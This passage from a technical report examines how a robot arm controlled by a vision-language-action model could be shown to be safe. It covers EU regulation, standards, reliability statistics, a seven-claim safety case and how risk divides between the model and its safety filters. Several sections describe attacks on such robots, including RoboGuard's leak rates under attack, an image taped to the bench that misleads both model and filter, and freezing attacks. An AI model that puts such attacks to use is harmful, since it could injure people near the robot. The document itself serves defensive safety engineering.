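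Even before then, the Machinery Regulation has requirements relevant to a robot controlled by a language model. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space. A safety filter can help keep a robot within its movement space, but its task is harder to define if it accepts free-form instructions. It is also debatable whether a model counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training.

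### Is the arm's model a safety component?

For AI in machinery, high-risk status depends largely on whether the AI is a safety component. According to the introduction to the EU's Omnibus, a system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only to hand over tools doesn't meet that test. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A VLA model that can drive a screwdriver into someone's hand therefore seems to qualify, unless a separate safeguard reliably prevents the injury. The definition doesn't specify how much weight to give that safeguard.

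AI in a product is high-risk only if an outside body must also assess the product before it goes on sale, and this second condition may matter more than the first. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for a short list of products, which includes machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. An ordinary robot arm with a conventional protective stop isn't on the list, so its VLA model could fall outside the high-risk category even if the model's failure could hurt someone. This gives manufacturers a legal reason, besides the technical ones, to keep machine learning out of their safety functions.

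None of these texts requires a mathematical certificate for a language model.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance | Published December 2025, voluntary | Tests, human oversight, separation and a return to conventional control |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current, next expected in early 2027 | Dependable safety functions, shown by analysis, tests and a controlled development process |
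| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, informative | Separation, or additional methods justified for each use |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | Requirements for AI in safety functions and for conventional functions that guard AI |
| ISO 10218 | New edition published 2025 | Separate safety functions with a stated reliability |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2022 and December 2024 | An argued safety case backed by tests |
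| EASA proposals | Published for consultation November 2025 | Documented assurance, with tests and possibly formal proofs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023, voluntary | A method for producing and assessing mathematical certificates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Evidence of appropriate robustness, which may include backup plans |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, AI additions due by August 2028 | Risk assessment and protective measures, with outside assessment for some machine-learning safety functions |

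### Should language models stay out of safety functions?

Engineers can verify a conventional protective stop separately from the language model. Its laser scanner, safety controller and brakes each have a narrow job and a known failure rate, and the stop works even if the model is wrong. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists several reasons why this kind of verification fails for learned models, among them the lack of a specification to test against and the limited share of situations that tests can cover. Better models may hallucinate less, but they will still lack that specification.

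The size of the reliability gap depends on how often the safety function is needed. If it is needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 allows it to fail up to one time in ten. RoboGuard let through 2.3% of unsafe plans under attack, which is within that limit. But a robot that accepts typed requests could face many attacks a day. The comparison also leaves out the standard's requirements for how engineers develop the software.

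Keeping the model out of the stop function also helps keep the stop independent of the policy. If both relied on the same model or camera, one misleading image could defeat both. A second model trained on the same data may also share the first one's mistakes.

A complete ban would also leave some hazards undetected, because conventional safety functions can't recognise them all. A scanner can't tell whether someone is ready to take the screwdriver or is looking the other way. According to the technical report itself, AI may offer new ways to reduce risk. The report's level C includes techniques that clearly add protection and whose failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable.

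That suggests letting a language model request a slower speed or a stop, but never cancel a stop or raise a speed limit. If the model misses a hazard, the conventional functions still protect the person as well as they would without the model. This works only where stopping is safe, and the model must not stop the arm so often that people start to ignore the model or switch it off. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

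Simpler safeguards can control some hazards that seem to require a language model. A barcode scanner on the gripper can compare a medicine bottle with the prescription, and a limit on tilt can keep hot water in a mug. Engineers can test both with methods that existing standards accept.

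## Which guarantees would together justify deployment?

The developer of the arm at the bench might have to convince an assessor that the arm will injure someone at most once in ten million hours, the strict end of SIL 2. This would require a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports every claim. The most direct evidence would be a record of injury-free operation, but nobody can collect a long enough one.

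### Thirty million hours

If injuries occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn). This chance drops to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without an injury, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one injury per ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without an injury. A single arm would have to run day and night for about 3,400 years, and 1,000 arms for about three and a half. One injury during the test would raise the total to about 47 million hours.

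Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In one of their examples, a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years on one test system and 114 years on 10,000. Debugging the software until it meets the target would also take too long. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability was 98% per input after the first bug fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

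Simulation is faster. Thirty million hours at the bench involve 540 billion policy queries, which 10,000 processors could compute in about two months at 100 milliseconds per query. The validity of the result would depend on whether the simulated people reach, hesitate and drop things as real people do. Rare behaviour matters most and is the hardest to check against reality.

Later researchers have looked for ways to combine test results with other evidence, including conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete set of prior beliefs about the failure rate, which engineers can seldom justify. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs and assumes the least favourable failure rates that fit them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses this method to find the lowest probability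 that software will handle its next m demands correctly.

For example, engineers might be 90% sure that a protective stop has no design fault and have seen it work 10,000 times in a row. The worst case is a fault that appears about once in 10,000 demands, which is rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to appear soon. Even allowing for such a fault, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is at most 0.4%.

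Such short-term claims can support deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for deploying self-driving vehicles this way. The proposal limits risk early on and allows stronger predictions as the vehicles accumulate safe operation.

These methods make better use of the evidence, but they don't get the whole arm to one in ten million. A 90% belief that there are no faults may be reasonable for a simple stop but would be hard to defend for a VLA model with billions of parameters that visibly fails in tests.

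Repeated tests may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If an arm hands over the same screwdriver 10,000 times without failing, the successes may mainly show that the tests resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, under some conservative assumptions, further failure-free runs eventually reduce confidence.

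Measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. For the arm, the practical course is to test the parts that are allowed to fail fairly often and use proofs for the parts that must almost never fail.

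### Seven claims

The developer first has to specify the unsafe states, which might include a fast-moving tool near a hand, a hand trapped against the bench, and an open gripper above a person. The evidence for this list is a hazard analysis, which other engineers can review but nobody can prove complete.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an incident that shows what a list of hazards can miss. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was issuing correct commands but could no longer send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's logic ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties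 that matter to the whole machine. At the bench, this means checking distance and force at the person's body, as well as whether each command is within its limits. Free-form instructions make the list of hazards harder to complete, since a request like "bring me the kettle" adds hot water to it. The language-driven systems built so far enforce rules for selected hazards.

Every safety calculation starts from a measured position, so the developer also needs a limit on sensing error. Engineers can measure the error and failure rate of a laser scanner. But *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a view, called the dependability perspective, that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system's model of the world. Wilkinson and colleagues' tests of filters for VLA models are consistent with this, since some of the collisions involved obstacles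 that were never in view.

The third claim is that every command reaches the motors through a verified check. Engineers can inspect the wiring and software to show that no other route exists, and they can prove the check correct if it is simple enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example that allows machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, which detect when a machine is about to leave its permitted range. Learned guards might be impossible to verify. Littlewood and Rushby recommend considering a monitor generated automatically from formal requirements. SafeTap's shield comes close to this for a simulated robot. Agarwal's filter would not satisfy the claim, because it executes the model's original command when it can't find a safe one.

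The check and the fallback also need proven limits on their worst-case execution times, so that they always meet their deadlines. The model does not need such a limit, because the fallback takes over when the model is late. The filters of Agarwal and of Wilkinson and colleagues run fast enough for the arm's 20-millisecond actions, but this is based on measured times, not proven limits.

The system must always be able to reach a safe state. Hafez and colleagues came closest to proving this for a language-driven machine, but only for obstacles that don't move. A robot arm working beside a person also needs a justified upper bound on how fast people move, and a fallback that releases a trapped hand instead of holding still.

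If these five claims were certain, an unsafe proposal by the model would do no harm. The sixth claim, that such proposals are rare, matters because the evidence for the other five is never perfect. Operating logs can show how often unsafe proposals occur in ordinary conditions, and a certificate can cover the altered inputs in a stated threat model. So far the evidence is discouraging. Without a filter, π0.5 collided in most episodes of the simulated obstacle tests, and a CertVLA certificate doesn't show that the certified actions are safe.

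Even counting unsafe proposals is difficult, because when a filter stops the arm, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. As Salako and Muhammad point out for cars, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so reviewers have to reconstruct the alternative from recorded data. If the logs don't record the type of each failure, four failures in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

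Finally, the guarantees must still hold after the model is updated. Proofs about the scanner, the check and the fallback remain valid if they don't rely on the model's behaviour, but the previously measured rate of unsafe proposals no longer applies. A retrained model may make new mistakes even if it makes fewer overall. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, notes that changes to the learned core change which failures the safety subsystem has to tolerate. The statistical methods that Salako and Muhammad cite for reusing evidence from an older version need assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. Li and colleagues list safety under continuous learning and across whole fleets as a direction for future research.

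### Dividing the risk between model and filter

Suppose the arm's model proposes one dangerous command an hour, or one in every 120 handovers. To keep injuries below one per ten million hours, the safeguards may miss at most one dangerous command in ten million. Testing can't show that either, because it would take 30 million challenges without a miss, or nine and a half years at one challenge every ten seconds.

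Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards is valid only if they fail independently. If a filter misses one dangerous command in 1,000 and a separate stop also misses one in 1,000, together they would miss one in a million under independence. But some situations are difficult for both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

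Littlewood and Rushby showed how to multiply probabilities for two safeguards when one is simple enough that it may have no design faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has a complex protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a simple hard-wired one. Either can shut down the reactor. For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby consider the probability that it contains any fault, rather than how often it fails. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails on a particular occasion and the simple one is flawed. Because a flaw is a permanent part of the design, once both probabilities are known, a failure of the complex system gives no information about whether the simple one is flawed. Engineers can therefore multiply the probability that the complex system fails by the probability that the simple one is flawed.

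At the bench, let d be the rate of dangerous proposals, F the chance that the filter misses one, I the chance that the stop has a design flaw, and C an allowance for flaws that affect both. Then

injury rate ≤ d × (C + F × I).

The formula is conservative because it assumes that a flawed stop fails every time the filter does. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for F and 10⁻² for I plausible for a well-designed pair, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the model makes one dangerous proposal an hour, the upper bound is one injury in 50,000 hours, which is 200 times the acceptable rate. To meet that rate, the model may make at most one dangerous proposal in 200 hours, or one in 24,000 handovers.

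That is demanding, but a developer can test it. Six hundred hours (25 days) without a dangerous proposal would support it with 95% confidence. For the filter, 3,000 challenges without a miss would support the value of F at the same confidence level. The two 5% chances of error add up, so confidence in both results together is only 90%.

Dividing the risk replaces 30 million hours of testing with a few weeks of testing and a thorough analysis of the stop and of everything the two safeguards share. However, I and C are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, because some doubt about requirements and shared causes always remains. If the filter and the stop used the same camera, 10⁻⁵ would be far too low a value for C.

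A robustness certificate could help to reduce d, but the benefit depends on whether the filter catches the dangerous proposals that remain. If the model makes one dangerous proposal an hour and the filter misses one in 1,000, a dangerous command gets through every 1,000 hours. A certificate that removes 99% of the dangerous proposals would extend that to every 100,000 hours if the filter's misses were spread evenly among them. But the remaining 1% may include every case that the filter misses, such as a grey glove in poor light. A dangerous command would then still get through every 1,000 hours, because the certificate would have removed only proposals that the filter already catches.

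An attacker can bring about this worst case by finding inputs that defeat both the model and the filter. A picture taped to the bench, for example, might draw the arm towards a person and also hide the person's hand from the filter's camera. F is then effectively 1, and d depends on how often the attacker tries. The attack doesn't change the chance that the stop is flawed, because changing the scene can exploit a design fault but can't create one. C + I is then about 1%, which is the developer's remaining doubt about the stop and the causes of failure it shares with the filter. Under attack, the evidence for the stop therefore matters far more than the average performance of the model or the filter.

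Each additional safeguard can also stop the arm unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby count this as a separate risk, which matters wherever stopping isn't safe.

### Three deployments

Deploying a language model requires the least evidence when it sets targets for a building's heating. The model might choose room temperatures once an hour, while a conventional controller accepts only values between 18 and 24°C and the boiler has its own cut-outs for pressure and overheating. Even a hostile model could then do little more than waste energy and make people uncomfortable. The weakest point in this safety argument is the list of unsafe states, which may be incomplete. If the model could also lower the temperature of stored hot water, *Legionella* bacteria might grow in the tank, and limits on room temperature wouldn't prevent it.

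Testing can also support more of the heating system's safety case. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could establish very low failure rates for a slow system if each test ran much faster than real time. The heating system makes one decision an hour, so at one second per decision, ten processors could test 30 million hours of operation in about five weeks. The test cases would still have to resemble real weather and requests.

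A planner for a warehouse robot needs more guarantees. It might send the robot to take pallet 12 to bay 3, while conventional software handles the steering. Whatever the plan is, a laser scanner protects people by stopping the wheels before a collision, but it can't detect that pallet 12 holds an oxidiser and bay 3 is full of solvents. For that hazard, the safety case needs a rule checker, an accurate inventory and a low rate of dangerous plans. In tests under attack, RoboGuard let through 2.3% to 5.2% of unsafe plans. At one malicious request an hour, that would mean a dangerous plan every 19 to 43 hours on average.

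A VLA model that moves a robot arm beside a person needs all seven claims in their strictest form. The person is always within reach, which leaves little time to stop, and a handover needs limits on speed and force as well as distance.

| Claim | Heating supervisor | Warehouse planner | VLA arm beside a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states specified | Limits on temperature and pressure | Collisions, and rules about loads and places | Contact, trapping, dangerous tools and whatever new instructions add |
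| Sensing error bounded | Thermometers and pressure sensors | Scanner for people, inventory for loads | Position of hands at close range |
| Every command checked | Fixed range of settings | Rule checker and protective stop | Safety filter and protective stop |
| Deadlines met | Within minutes for settings, faster for boiler cut-outs | Before departure for plans, milliseconds for the stop | Milliseconds |
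| Safe state reachable | Default settings or boiler shutdown | A stop, unless the robot blocks an exit | A stop or a release, depending on contact |
| Unsafe proposals rare | Mainly for comfort and cost | For hazards the scanner can't detect | For all hazards, including under attack |
| Guarantees survive updates | Yes, if the limits stay fixed | Repeat the tests of plans | Repeat the 600-hour test |

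### Contain the model or certify it?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should aim for "safe use of AI", and that the growing focus on "safe AI" is the opposite of what is required. Their earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), gives the underlying reason. Classical safety assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. The natural remedy is to design the machine so that its safety doesn't depend on the model. Once engineers have proved that the safeguards contain even the model's worst possible command, the model doesn't need a certificate, because making it more robust can't strengthen that proof.

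People who want the model itself certified can reply that a proof about the safeguard is seldom complete. A safeguard that uses a neural network to recognise hands, for example, also depends on machine learning. Containment doesn't counter every attack either. Li and colleagues want safety to become a design objective for VLA models alongside capability. Their survey includes freezing attacks, which aim to make a robot stop acting, and a safeguard that can only stop the robot can't help against those. Limits on position and speed also can't prevent a robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

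Containment is the stronger approach to preventing contact injuries, as long as the stop uses sensors that the model doesn't share. To prevent medication errors, containment requires a check against the prescription. If no such check is possible, a stability certificate wouldn't replace it, because a stable choice can still be wrong. Du and Chan add that they prefer to keep language models in a supervisory role because of what existing theory can prove, not because of a fundamental limit.

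A certificate has a narrower use in the arm's safety case. The 600-hour test measures how often the model proposes something dangerous in ordinary conditions, without an attacker. If a certificate showed that the model would propose the same actions for every altered image in the threat model, the measured rate would also hold under those attacks. CertVLA offers an approximate version of this for printed patches, in which the actions can differ up to a threshold. The developer would therefore have to count a proposal as dangerous if any action within that threshold could hurt someone.
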